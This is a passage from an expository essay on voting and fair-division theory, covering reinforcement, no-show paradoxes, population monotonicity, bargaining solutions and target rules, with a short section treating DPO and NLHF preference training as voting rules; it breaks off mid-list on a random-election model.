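Pivato (2013), in *Variable-population voting rules*, went further and studied reinforcement for anonymous votes of any kind, without assuming neutrality or continuity. He showed that it leads to a class he calls balance rules. Roughly, each pair of options has its own set of scales, every vote adds a weight to each set of scales, and an option wins if no rival outweighs it. If a form of neutrality is also assumed, balance rules reduce to scoring rules, though the scores need not be ordinary numbers. For example, a score can be a pair of numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

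Head-to-head majority voting looks like a balance rule in which every voter has the same weight on every scale, but a rule has to pick an option. When majority preferences form a cycle, every option loses to some other option.

### The clash with head-to-head majorities

Suppose three core members choose among a, b and c. Two rank them b, a, c and one ranks them a, b, c. Option b beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner. Six borderline members then join, two with each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each option comes first twice, second twice and last twice among the six, so their votes seem to cancel out.

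| Head-to-head vote | Three core members | Six newcomers | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 to 2 | 4 to 2 | 5 to 4 |
| a against c | 3 to 0 | 2 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| b against c | 3 to 0 | 4 to 2 | 7 to 2 |

The Condorcet winner is now a. The newcomers prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 4 to 2, so as a group they have no favourite, but their votes still count in each head-to-head contest. Their margin of two for a over b is enough to overturn b's lead of one. Their margin of two for c over a cuts a's lead in that contest from three to one, so a still wins it.

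A scoring rule would have kept b, because the six newcomers give all three options the same total however many points each place is worth. Under the Borda count, for example, the core gives b 5 points, a 4 and c 0, and the newcomers add 6 to each.

This example proves that no rule can both satisfy reinforcement and always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. If b is among the rule's choices for the six newcomers alone, then b wins in both groups and reinforcement requires b for the nine, although the Condorcet winner is a. If b is not among those choices, then a or c is, and the same argument works with a different core. For a, the core is two voters who rank the candidates a, c, b and one who ranks them c, a, b. The Condorcet winner is a among those three voters but c among the nine.

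Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved this impossibility for three or more options. With only two options, majority voting is a scoring rule, so there is no clash. Their proof needs at least 13 voters. In 2022 the economist Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which the clash occurs, and Brandt and colleagues used automated logic solvers to find it. With three options, every rule that elects Condorcet winners violates reinforcement once there are eight voters. With up to seven, both properties are satisfied by certain versions of maximin, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

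For larger groups, the ways to reconcile reinforcement with electing Condorcet winners change the type of outcome a rule produces. For example, the maximal lotteries rule produces a lottery over the options. It elects a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists, and it still satisfies a version of reinforcement.

### Which newcomers cancel out?

Which groups of newcomers cancel out depends on the rule, so scoring rules are not always steadier than head-to-head rules. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) uses an axiom called Neutral Reversal, under which adding two voters with opposite rankings must not change the result. Every rule that depends only on head-to-head margins satisfies this axiom, because the two voters cancel in every contest. Plurality, which is a scoring rule, violates it, as does instant runoff.

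The three core members, who give b two first places and a one, illustrate this for plurality. If two voters with the ranking a, b, c and two with the opposite ranking, c, b, a, join them, every head-to-head margin stays the same, so b is still the Condorcet winner. But a now has three first places, while b and c have two each, so a wins under plurality. The six circular newcomers, by contrast, change the Condorcet winner but not the plurality winner.

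Neither kind affects the outcome of the Borda count, because an option's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in its head-to-head contests. Among the core members, b gets 2 votes against a and 3 against c, so its score is 5. Merlin reports that, up to rescaling, no other scoring rule can be computed from head-to-head votes in this way, and that Young used a related property to characterise the Borda count in 1974. Young showed that it is the only neutral, faithful rule with reinforcement under which all options tie whenever every head-to-head vote is tied.

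This is an advantage when it is unclear who counts as a member, but a narrow one. A borderline group's rankings are unlikely to form perfect cycles or pairs of exact opposites, and any remaining imbalance changes the Borda scores.

### Agreement on a whole ranking

When the outcome is a ranking of all the options, a rule can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet's principle. Kemeny's rule scores each possible ranking by counting, for every voter, the pairs of options that the voter and the ranking put in the same order. The ranking with the highest total wins. Young and Levenglick proved that this is the only neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement for rankings and a version of Condorcet's principle. Under their version, if a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking may place y directly above x. If x and y tie and are adjacent in a winning ranking, swapping them must produce another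 winning ranking.

The example with nine voters shows how the rule avoids the clash. Among the three core members, the ranking b, a, c wins with 8 points. Among the six newcomers, the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b tie for first with 10 points each. No ranking wins in both groups, so reinforcement does not restrict the result when they merge. Among all nine voters, the ranking a, b, c wins with 17 points, against 16 for b, a, c.

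The top option still changes from b to a, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't help anyone who cares only about the winner. It guarantees that the merged group keeps the same top option only when both groups agree on the whole ranking, which is a demanding condition when there are ten options.

Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, shows that Kemeny's rule and ordinary scoring rules belong to the same family. In this family, voters give points to ordered pairs of options, depending on where the two stand in the voter's ranking, and the ranking that collects the most points wins. Because points are added up across voters, a ranking that wins in two separate groups also wins when they merge.

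Instant runoff also produces a ranking if the options are listed in reverse order of elimination. Lederer proves in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* that instant runoff fails reinforcement even in this form but satisfies a weaker condition, quasi-reinforcement. This condition requires that if every winning ranking of one group also wins in the other, the merged group has exactly the first group's winning rankings. It differs from reinforcement only when both groups have ties. The example of the residents and students at the start doesn't violate quasi-reinforcement because the two groups had different rankings: bridge, ferry, tunnel for the residents and bridge, tunnel, ferry for the students.

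The same paper cites an example by Eberl and Lederer (2026) in which a small change in the profile almost reverses the ranking chosen by Kemeny's rule. So a rule can fully satisfy reinforcement and still be very sensitive to small changes in the profile.

### What a group with a vague boundary gets from reinforcement

Suppose the core chooses x, and each layer of borderline members would also choose x if it voted alone. Under a rule with reinforcement, x then wins no matter how many of the layers the group admits or in what order. This holds even if a layer's vote is tied, as long as x is among the tied options. The group needs to know only which options win in each layer, not anyone's full ranking.

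If a rule preserves agreement when groups merge, that property also helps explain reversals. If x was the core's only winner and admitting a layer unseated it, x cannot have been among that layer's own winners. Under instant runoff or a rule that elects Condorcet winners, the layer may have chosen x too. The residents and students each chose the bridge but together chose the tunnel, so neither group could fairly blame the other for the result.

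The guarantee covers fewer cases when the boundary is free, because a layer may then be any set of borderline members, including a single person. A faithful rule picks a lone voter's favourite, so the guarantee applies only if every borderline member ranks x first. The safety test for scoring rules covers more cases because it uses the size of the core's lead. In the earlier Borda example, B won on all eight possible boundaries even though two of the three borderline members ranked C first.

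If a layer and the core choose different options, reinforcement does not restrict what the merged group may choose. Suppose 100 core members vote by plurality, with 51 for the bridge and 49 for the ferry. Eleven newcomers then join, of whom 6 vote for the tunnel and 5 for the ferry. The ferry now wins with 54 votes to the bridge's 51 and the tunnel's 6, although neither group would have chosen it alone.

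If the newcomers choose something other than x, x must stop winning somewhere on the line from the core's point to the newcomers' point. Continuity ensures that this doesn't happen right at the core's point, unless the core was tied, but it doesn't determine how far away it happens. In a vote between two options, that distance depends on the core's margin and the newcomers' net lean, as in the earlier voting formula.

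## Can new members make the result worse for themselves?

Under some voting rules, people who join a group can change its decision to one they like less. Suppose 13 core members use instant runoff to choose among x, y and z. Three rank the options x > y > z, four rank them y > z > x, and six rank them z > y > x. Two borderline members then join, who both rank them x > y > z.

| Round | x | y | z | Result |
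|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 members, first round | 3 | 4 | 6 | x drops out |
| 13 members, second round | – | 7 | 6 | y wins |
| 15 members, first round | 5 | 4 | 6 | y drops out |
| 15 members, second round | 5 | – | 10 | z wins |

Among the 13, x has the fewest first places, and when it drops out its three votes pass to y, which beats z by 7 to 6. The newcomers raise x to five first places, so y drops out instead. Its four supporters prefer z to x, and z wins by 10 to 5. By joining, the newcomers get their last choice, z, instead of their second choice, y.

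A single newcomer would only have tied x with y for last place. With two to six newcomers, z wins; with seven, x and z tie in the final round; and with eight, x wins. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, derived this range for the general case. The newcomers must outnumber the gap in first places between the original winner and the option that came last (here 4 − 3 = 1), but be too few to make their own favourite win the final round.

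### Participation and positive involvement

A rule satisfies participation if nobody gets a result they like less by joining the electorate than by staying out. For a rule f that picks a single winner, a profile P and a newcomer i, this means that i likes f(P + i) at least as much as f(P). Theorists call a violation a no-show paradox, because the voter would do better not to show up. (Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams coined the name in 1983 for a narrower failure, in which new voters turn their last choice from a loser into a winner. Moulin later widened it. The example above counts in both senses.)

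Scoring rules satisfy participation if a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one and the group breaks ties in a fixed order. A newcomer who ranks y above z gives y at least as many points as z, so the newcomer cannot cause z to overtake y. Choosing the option with the highest sum of utilities satisfies participation for the same reason.

A weaker condition, positive involvement, requires only that if x is winning, adding members who rank x first cannot make x lose. Instant runoff satisfies it. If x wins and a newcomer ranks x first, x has one more vote in every round while the other options have the same votes as before, so they drop out in the same order. The two newcomers in the example got a worse result by joining because the core's winner was only their second choice.

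Under some rules, a new member can even make an option lose by ranking it first. Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score, is an example. If two voters rank the options a, c, b, two rank them b, a, c and two rank them c, b, a, all three options tie with 6 Borda points. Adding a voter who ranks them c, a, b changes the scores to 8 for c, 7 for a and 6 for b. The rule then removes b, and a beats c by 4 votes to 3, so c no longer shares first place.

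Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, find failures of participation harder to excuse when the new voter ranks the original winner first. Suppose x was winning and the new voter ranks the options z, x, y. This vote supports x against y, but also z against x. If majority preferences form a cycle, and z is the main threat to x but no threat to y, the vote may hurt x more than it hurts y, so a change of winner from x to y is less absurd than it looks. A voter who ranks x first supports nothing against x, so this excuse does not apply.

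### Moulin's theorem

In 1988 Moulin proved that, with four or more options, no single-winner rule can satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. His proof needed 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used automated logic solvers to show that the conflict first arises with 12 voters. One of their arguments uses 17 voters but is short enough to give in full, and it only adds voters.

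The argument starts with ten voters and four options. Two voters rank them a, b, d, c, three rank them b, d, c, a, three rank them c, a, b, d, and two rank them d, c, a, b. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this profile unchanged, so it is enough to refute a rule that picks a or b here, because the same argument with the letters swapped refutes a rule that picks c or d.

1. Two voters with the ranking a, b, c, d join. By participation the winner is still a or b, since c or d would be worse for them.
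2. Suppose the winner is now a. Three voters with the ranking a, c, b, d join. Their favourite is winning, so a must go on winning. But c now beats a, b and d by 8 to 7 each, so the rule has to elect c.
3. Suppose instead that the winner is b. Five voters with the ranking b, a, c, d join, and b must go on winning. But a now beats b and c by 9 to 8 and d by 12 to 5, so the rule has to elect a.

Both branches end in a contradiction in the same way. The newcomers' second choice already leads their favourite by more votes than they can cancel, and it needs their support to beat the other options. With more than four options, every voter can rank the extra ones at the bottom, and the two conditions together prevent any of those from winning.

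The 12-voter proof removes voters as well as adding them. No proof for four options can use fewer voters, because the solver also found a rule for four options that meets both conditions with up to 11 voters. The rule is a look-up table with about 1.2 million entries, and nobody has found a simpler description of it. A committee of 11 choosing among four options could therefore meet both conditions in principle, but not by using the familiar rules. Brandt and colleagues show that, with four options, every version of maximin violates participation once there are seven voters, and every way of picking the top option from Kemeny's rankings violates it once there are four voters.

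With three options, maximin elects Condorcet winners and also satisfies participation, provided it breaks ties in a fixed order. Maximin compares only each option's worst head-to-head margin. Suppose a newcomer ranks the options a, b, c. Both of a's margins rise by one, so its worst margin rises by one. Both of c's margins fall by one, while b's worst margin falls by at most one, so c cannot overtake b. Only a can overtake b, and the newcomer prefers a. This argument fails with four options. If the newcomer ranks them a, b, c, d, b's worst margin may be against a and fall, while c's is against d and rises, so c can overtake b. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt and colleagues show that, with three options, any homogeneous single-winner rule that elects Condorcet winners and satisfies participation must always choose one of maximin's winners.

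A related problem arises even when the number of voters is fixed. Peters proved that, with four or more options and enough voters, every single-winner rule that elects Condorcet winners sometimes gives a voter a better result if they submit their ranking in reverse. This cannot happen under a rule that satisfies participation, since reversing a ballot is equivalent to leaving the electorate and rejoining with the opposite ranking.

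### Opinions on a line

Moulin's theorem applies when voters may hold any ranking. If the options and voters lie on a left-right line, and people prefer options nearer to themselves, then under a rule that elects Condorcet winners, joining cannot make the result worse for new members. On such a line there is always an option that no rival beats, and the rule elects one of these. Suppose it elects a, and a group of new members all prefer b to a. Without them, a would beat b by even more, so the remaining voters would not have chosen b.

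Instant runoff is prone to this problem. In *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, Mohsin (2026) simulated elections of this kind and looked for groups of voters who would all have preferred the result if the group had not voted. With nine options, up to about 95% of the simulated profiles contained such a group. These voters were usually near the ends of the line, as in the opening example, which fits on a line with y in the middle. Their votes keep an extreme option in the contest, so its moderate neighbour is eliminated and an option further from them wins.

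The 95% figure counts profiles in which at least one group, of any size and make-up, would have gained by staying away, and a town's actual borderline residents will seldom be exactly that group. But the figures for particular groups are still a concern. In simulations with five options, Mohsin removed three voters who all ranked the option next to one end first and the end option second. Without their votes, the result was better for them in 14% of profiles and worse in about 1%.

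### How often it happens

Real elections look much better than that. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, examined 182 American instant-runoff elections without a first-round majority and found that no-show paradoxes and most of the method's other known faults rarely occurred.

One prominent exception was Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Nick Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. About 34,000 people had ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If 5,400 of them had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated instead, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Those 5,400 people were less than 3% of the voters, about as many as a dispute over residency might add or remove.

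Theoretical estimates are higher. McCune and Wilson consider three-candidate elections in which every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. In 7.29% of these elections, adding some group of voters with identical rankings makes their last choice win. McCune and Wilson give a real example from the 2023 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 8, where Andrea Jenkins beat Soren Stevenson by 3,894 votes to 3,856. Adding 3,000 voters who ranked Stevenson last, behind Jenkins, would have elected Stevenson. But only about 7,900 people had voted for the top three candidates, so the new voters would have had to be more than a third as numerous as the existing ones and all vote the same way. Because the 7.29% estimate allows groups of that size, it is too pessimistic for cases where the boundary of membership is merely vague.

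Holliday and Pacuit cite an earlier simulation study of six rules that elect Condorcet winners. With four options, the paradox occurred in under 4% of cases for every rule except Copeland's, and it became much more common as the number of options grew. They warn against taking comfort from low rates, because most rules agree with each other most of the time. They argue that anyone choosing between a rule that violates positive involvement and one that satisfies it should look at the profiles where the two disagree. In their own simulations, violations were far more frequent in those profiles.

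### One more annotator

Developers train language models partly on human annotators' judgments about which of several answers is best, and the annotators often disagree. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treat two of the training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), as voting rules. Both methods start from the probability that the model already gives each answer and adjust it using the annotators' comparisons. Since the outcome is a set of probabilities, positive involvement here requires that adding an annotator who ranks an answer first never lowers that answer's probability. Negative involvement requires that adding an annotator who ranks an answer last never raises its probability.

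Both methods violate both conditions, whatever the setting of the parameter that controls how close the trained model stays to its starting point. A comparable rule based on Borda scores satisfies them. DPO's failure is a little surprising, because researchers often describe it as a form of Borda count. In effect, DPO estimates a strength for each answer from all the comparisons, raises it to a power (the tenth, at a common setting) and multiplies the result by the answer's starting probability. An annotator who ranks answer b first also ranks the other answers, and those comparisons can raise a rival's estimated strength relative to b's, a change that the tenth power then magnifies.

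The paper tests this on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 profiles in which an average of about 17 people rank four answers. In one case, with starting probabilities from the model Mistral Nemo, adding one person who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. In another, with the model Qwen2.5, adding one person who ranked an answer last raised that answer's probability from 7% to more than 99%.

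Those are extreme cases, and they depend on starting probabilities that heavily favour one answer. When all four answers started with equal probability, DPO's violations were negligible, but NLHF still produced large ones, such as a fall from 23% to 4% for the newcomer's favourite. In most profiles, one person also has little effect. Depending on the settings, between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 profiles contained someone who could move a probability by at least one percentage point. Of these, up to about 22% showed a violation of at least one point under DPO and up to about 18% under NLHF, and the typical violation was 5 to 10 points. When Holliday and colleagues trained models with DPO, virtually all the predicted violations appeared. They conclude that developers should be more modest about how well these methods match a model to people's preferences, not that the methods are misconceived.

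### Including people out of respect

Under a rule that violates participation, including someone can make the result worse for that person. A group that is unsure whether someone belongs therefore can't assume that including them is safe and that the only risk is listening to one person too many. The 13 core members at the start could admit the two borderline members out of respect for their wishes and thereby give them the option they like least. The newcomers could protect themselves by abstaining, but only if they knew fairly well how everybody else was going to vote.

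Instant runoff also makes it harder to predict the effect of changing who counts as a member. The safety test for scoring rules can ignore borderline members who prefer the current winner to its rival, but ignoring them under instant runoff is a mistake. Both newcomers preferred y to z, yet admitting them made z win, so a supporter of z could have campaigned for their admission. A group that knows which of two options its borderline members prefer still does not know which of the two their admission would help.

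### Is majority rule worth the risk?

Defenders of Condorcet's principle can reply that their rules harm newcomers only in unusual circumstances. Suppose y is the Condorcet winner without the newcomers and z is the Condorcet winner with them. Since y beats z without them and z beats y with them, on balance they must have voted for z over y, so they cannot all have preferred y. A rule that elects Condorcet winners can therefore harm all the newcomers only if at least one of the two electorates has no Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson find that 6.25% of three-candidate elections have no Condorcet winner in their model, and practically none in real data.

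Scoring rules avoid the paradox, but any scoring rule will sometimes fail to select a Condorcet winner. A group that cares about majorities could reasonably prefer a majority-consistent rule, under which the paradox appears only when majority preferences form a cycle. With only three options, the group can avoid the paradox entirely by using maximin.

Holliday and Pacuit describe a view on which even rare violations of positive involvement matter, because they suggest that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle. This casts doubt on the rule's choices even in elections where no violation occurs. The objection has less force against maximin, which satisfies positive involvement with any number of options and violates only the stronger condition.

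The defence from majority rule doesn't work for instant runoff. In the opening example, y beats both its rivals before and after the newcomers arrive, so any rule that elects Condorcet winners would have elected y both times. In Alaska, Begich also beat both Palin and Peltola head-to-head, and would have done so without the 5,400 voters.

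## Can newcomers help some existing members and hurt others?

When newcomers raised the library board's median opening hours in the earlier example, the member who wanted 20 hours a week lost and the member who wanted 60 gained. So the two have opposite interests in who counts as a member. If the newcomers' membership is in doubt, the first has a reason to argue that they never belonged to the board, and the second to argue that they always did.

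In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), the economist William Thomson proposed ruling out such conflicts by requiring that everybody contribute if supporting an extra person takes sacrifices. Thomson and Terje Lensberg present this as a form of solidarity in their chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989). The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone else's, so some existing members will usually have to give something up, and none of the others should gain.

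### Population monotonicity

Let P be the profile of the existing members and P′ the profile of the newcomers. A rule f satisfies population monotonicity if, for every P and P′, at least one of these statements is true:

- every existing member likes f(P + P′) at least as much as f(P);
- every existing member likes f(P) at least as much as f(P + P′).

Whether a rule satisfies the condition depends on who gains and who loses, however far the outcome moves. In the earlier lottery among 21 members, two newcomers made B slightly more likely to win and A and C slightly less likely. That small shift violates the condition because it helps the seven members with the ranking B, D, C, A and hurts the five with the ranking A, C, B, D. A rule that moves the outcome a long way can still satisfy the condition if all the existing members lose.

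### Sharing bread and cheese

Thomson first applied the condition to bargaining. A group chooses among possible agreements, each of which gives every member some level of utility, and everybody gets zero if they fail to agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the members' utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each member the same fraction of the most that member could get under any agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

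Suppose Ann and Ben have a kilo of bread and a kilo of cheese. Ann eats only sandwiches made from equal weights of bread and cheese. Ben eats only cheese, so any bread Ann doesn't use is wasted. If Ann uses t kilos of cheese, her utility is t and Ben's is 1 − t. The product of their utilities, t(1 − t), is largest when t is 1/2, so the Nash solution gives each of them half the cheese. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does the same, since either of them could have had the whole kilo.

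Then Carl, who eats only bread, arrives. He can have the 1 − t kilos that Ann doesn't use, so the product becomes t(1 − t)(1 − t), which is largest when t is 1/3.

| Solution | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, before Carl | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Nash, with Carl | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, before Carl | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with Carl | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the Nash solution, Ben gets more cheese because somebody has turned up who wants bread. Ben and Carl both do better when Ann makes fewer sandwiches, so two factors in the product now pull against her one. This violates population monotonicity. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Carl gets bread that nobody was eating, and Ann and Ben stay level. (Apart from the food and the labels, this is a three-person problem from Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*.)

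The example needs two goods because, according to *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, the Nash solution satisfies the condition when the group divides a single good but can violate it with two or more. With one good, an extra gram would raise every member's utility by the same percentage at the Nash outcome. A newcomer's share has to come from somebody, and if there are no increasing returns, those percentages stay equal only if every existing member gives something up.

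Thomson proved in 1983 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity and four other conditions. The outcome must be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agreement is better for everybody. It must not depend on people's names, and it must not jump when the available agreements change slightly. The solution must also be scale invariant, which means that multiplying one person's utilities by a constant multiplies that person's result by the same constant and changes nothing else. The group therefore doesn't have to decide whether Ann enjoys a sandwich more than Ben enjoys cheese.

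Solidarity of this kind can be wasteful. If a second bread-eater, Dan, joins the other three, then Ann, Carl and Dan all need bread and can get at most a third of a kilo each. Ben must also take a third, which leaves a third of a kilo of cheese unused. Giving it to Ben would hurt nobody, but solidarity rules it out, because Dan's arrival would then raise Ben's share from a half to two-thirds while Ann's fell from a half to a third. The theorem therefore uses the weak form of Pareto-optimality.

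### Leaving with a share

People can also leave a group, and then it matters what they take with them. Thomson (2011), in *Consistency and its converse*, connects two conditions in this way. If the people who leave go empty-handed, solidarity among those who remain is population monotonicity read backwards. If they take their shares with them, solidarity usually amounts to consistency, which requires that the people who remain keep exactly what they had. (This is the fair-division sense of the word, not reinforcement.)

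The Nash solution is consistent, meaning that if some members leave with their agreed utilities, the solution gives the remaining members the same utilities as before. Otherwise, the remaining members could reach an agreement with a larger product of utilities. Multiplying that product by the departed members' unchanged utilities would give a larger product for the whole group, so the original agreement could not have been the Nash outcome.

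The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not consistent, as the shared meal shows. Ann, Ben and Carl each have half a kilo, and Ben goes home with his cheese. Ann and Carl still have a kilo of bread but only half a kilo of cheese, so Ann could now get at most half a kilo, while Carl could still get a whole kilo. Applying the solution again gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum, or 1/3 of a kilo for Ann and 2/3 for Carl. Ann loses a sixth of a kilo because Ben left with the share the solution had given him.

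Lensberg proved in 1988 that the Nash solution is the only one that always picks a single, Pareto-optimal agreement, ignores names, is scale invariant and is consistent. Thomson sketches the proof, which works by inventing an extra person:

1. Take any bargaining problem between two people. By scale invariance, the units can be chosen so that the Nash outcome gives both of them the same amount, a.
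2. Add a third person and build a larger problem out of three copies of the original, with the three people rotating through its two roles. The person left out of each copy gets a.
3. The three people now have interchangeable positions, so a solution that ignores names and wastes nothing must give each of them a.
4. Let the third person leave with a. The other two face the original problem again, and by consistency they keep a each, which is its Nash outcome.

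This works directly if the edge of the set of possible agreements is straight for long enough around the Nash outcome. Otherwise the proof has to add more people or, if the edge is curved, use a continuity argument. The theorem would fail if there were only two potential bargainers, because consistency would then require almost nothing.

So the two demands lead to different solutions, even though both express solidarity and most of the other conditions are the same. The conflict depends on scale invariance. A group willing to compare utilities could use the egalitarian solution, which gives everybody the same utility, set as high as possible. Existing members then gain or lose together, so the solution satisfies population monotonicity. Thomson notes that it is also consistent in problems where its outcome is fully Pareto-optimal.

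For a group with a vague boundary, population monotonicity is usually more relevant than consistency, because a person removed from a town's list of residents doesn't take a share of the town's budget with them. Consistency matters once the group has begun to hand out shares, because it means the group doesn't have to redo the division each time somebody collects theirs. Theorists disagree about whether this makes consistency a principle of fairness or only a practical convenience. Thomson (2012) discusses this dispute in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*.

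### A point on a line

A library's opening hours are the same for everyone, so they can't be divided into shares. Consistency of this kind has no obvious application there, but population monotonicity does. Suppose members have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has an ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. Ching and Thomson (1993), in *Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences*, worked out which rules satisfy population monotonicity in this case.

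They added efficiency, which means that no other outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. On a line, this keeps the outcome between the lowest and highest ideal points. The rules that satisfy both conditions are exactly the target rules. Each has a fixed target, a, and the outcome is

- a, if a lies between the lowest and highest ideal points;
- the lowest ideal point, if a is below it;
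- the highest ideal point, if a is above it.

Suppose three members have ideal points 2, 5 and 8, and two people whose ideal point is 7 join them.

| Rule | Outcome before | Outcome after | Member at 2 | Member at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7 | 2 further away | 2 closer |
| Average | 5 | 5.8 | 0.8 further away | 0.8 closer |
| Target of 4 | 4 | 4 | no change | no change |

Under both the median and the average, newcomers can help one existing member at another's expense. With a target of 4, the outcome stays at 4 even if a thousand people at 7 join.

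When the target lies outside the members' range, a newcomer can change the outcome. With a target of 1, the outcome for the three original members is 2, the ideal point nearest to the target. If someone with an ideal point of 0 joins, the target falls inside the range and the outcome moves to 1. This is further from all three original members' ideal points, so the rule still satisfies population monotonicity.

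### Why only target rules remain

Efficiency does much of the work in this result. The argument below assumes that members judge outcomes by distance.

1. Newcomers never help anyone who was already there. If they helped one existing member, population monotonicity would mean that they hurt none, so the old outcome was not efficient for the existing members.
2. Newcomers whose ideal points lie within the existing range cannot move the outcome. Any move within that range is towards the member at one end and away from the member at the other.
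3. Newcomers from outside the range cannot move an outcome that lies strictly inside it. Suppose the ideal points run from 2 to 8, the outcome is 4, and somebody at 9 joins. A move to anywhere between 4 and 9 would help the member at 8 and hurt the member at 2, and a move down would do the opposite. The same argument then covers a newcomer at 10, another at 11, and so on. By step 2, the people in between make no difference, so a newcomer at 100 could not move the outcome alone either.
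4. The number 4 is therefore the target for every electorate. Take a second group with ideal points on both sides of 4 and merge it with the first. The merged group gets 4, and by step 2 the second group must have had 4 already. A group that lies entirely above 4 must get its lowest ideal point. If it got anything higher, newcomers from below could never bring the outcome down to 4.

Some target rules never produce an outcome strictly inside the range. For example, a rule that always picks the lowest ideal point has, in effect, an infinitely low target. A club that spends only what its most frugal member will accept uses this rule.

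Klaus and Protopapas (2020), in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*, review how far the result extends. Target rules also emerge when the group is fixed and everybody else must gain together or lose together whenever one member changes their mind. They also emerge on road networks without loops. On a circle, such as a ring road around a lake, no rule for choosing one location is both efficient and population monotonic. In Klaus and Protopapas's own model, the outcome can be a set of points, such as a shortlist of hospital sites, and people judge a set by its best and worst points. The target then becomes an interval. With a target from 3 to 6, a group with ideal points 2, 5 and 8 gets the whole interval, and a group with ideal points 5, 7 and 8 gets the part from 5 to 6.

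In *Solidarity and Probabilistic Target Rules*, Ehlers and Klaus (2001) found that target rules are still the only ones that satisfy both efficiency and solidarity, even when a rule can choose a lottery over locations.

### Steady outcomes and sudden ones

A group with a vague boundary can easily check a target rule. If core members have ideal points on both sides of the target, the outcome is the same wherever the boundary runs, whether the boundary is nested or free. The group doesn't need to know how many borderline members there are or what they want.

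If the core lies entirely on one side of the target, one newcomer can move the outcome a long way. Suppose a thousand members have ideal points between 2 and 8 and the target is 50. The outcome is 8. Admitting one person with an ideal point of 40 moves it to 40, whereas the median of such a large group would hardly move. All thousand existing members are worse off, so the change is consistent with population monotonicity.

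The same thing happens in a vote between a bridge and a tunnel. Once a group contains supporters of both, any change of winner helps one side and hurts the other, so newcomers cannot change the winner. Any two divided groups must also have the same winner, because neither group's winner can change if they merge. One option, say the bridge, therefore wins whenever opinions are divided, and the tunnel wins only if everybody wants it. If 999 core members all want the tunnel, they get it, but admitting one supporter of the bridge reverses the result. Klaus and Protopapas report a similar theorem for rules that rank many options, where the default is an entire status-quo ranking.

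Under a target rule, only the lowest and highest preferences count, however many people hold each view. If a thousand people want 7 and one wants 4, a target of 4 gives them 4. One can reasonably object that solidarity is the wrong demand to make of a vote. Ann and Ben have to feed Carl, so it makes sense to ask how they share the burden. But voters bring opinions, and people who want longer opening hours can fairly expect to benefit when more people agree with them. On this view, the two newcomers at 7 get the right influence under the median, and a rule that disregards them is flawed.

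The objection is weaker when membership is in dispute. Under a target rule, core members can't gain by bringing in allies whose membership is doubtful, so they have one less reason to fight over who counts as a member. They can still have a reason to keep people out. With the target of 1, all three existing members would want to exclude the newcomer at 0.

A target rule is steady because it relies on a default that the members did not choose as members. They could not choose it by an ordinary vote without losing the guarantee. If they set the target at their own median, admitting new people would move the median and the target with it. The theorem requires the same target for every electorate, so somebody has to fix it before anyone decides who belongs. The same would be true of a default for humanity's extrapolated volition. A town's founders could write 30 hours a week into the library's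 charter. The library would then open for 30 hours as long as at least one resident wanted 30 or fewer and another wanted 30 or more, even if all the others wanted 60.

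## How often does a small change of membership change the result?

Few electorates would accept a target rule. Under ordinary voting rules, newcomers reverse the result when there are enough of them, with enough influence and a strong enough preference for another option, to overcome the winner's margin. Theorists have estimated how often this happens by studying random elections. Evidence from real votes is patchier, and much of it concerns changes in how people vote rather than who votes.

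### Elections decided by coin tosses

In the simplest model, each member tosses a fair coin to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. With n voters, the winner's margin is typically about √n votes, which is 100 votes among 10,000 people and 1,000 votes among a million. Ten extra people who all voted against the winner would reverse the result whenever the margin was below ten. This happens about 8% of the time with 10,000 voters and 0.8% of the time with a million. With B extra people, the chance is roughly 0.8 × B/√n, as long as B is well below √n.

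Xia proved that the same pattern holds with more options and under most familiar rules. The model has three steps:

1. An imaginary adversary gives each voter a set of odds over the possible rankings, chosen from a fixed menu. Every ranking must have at least some minimum chance.
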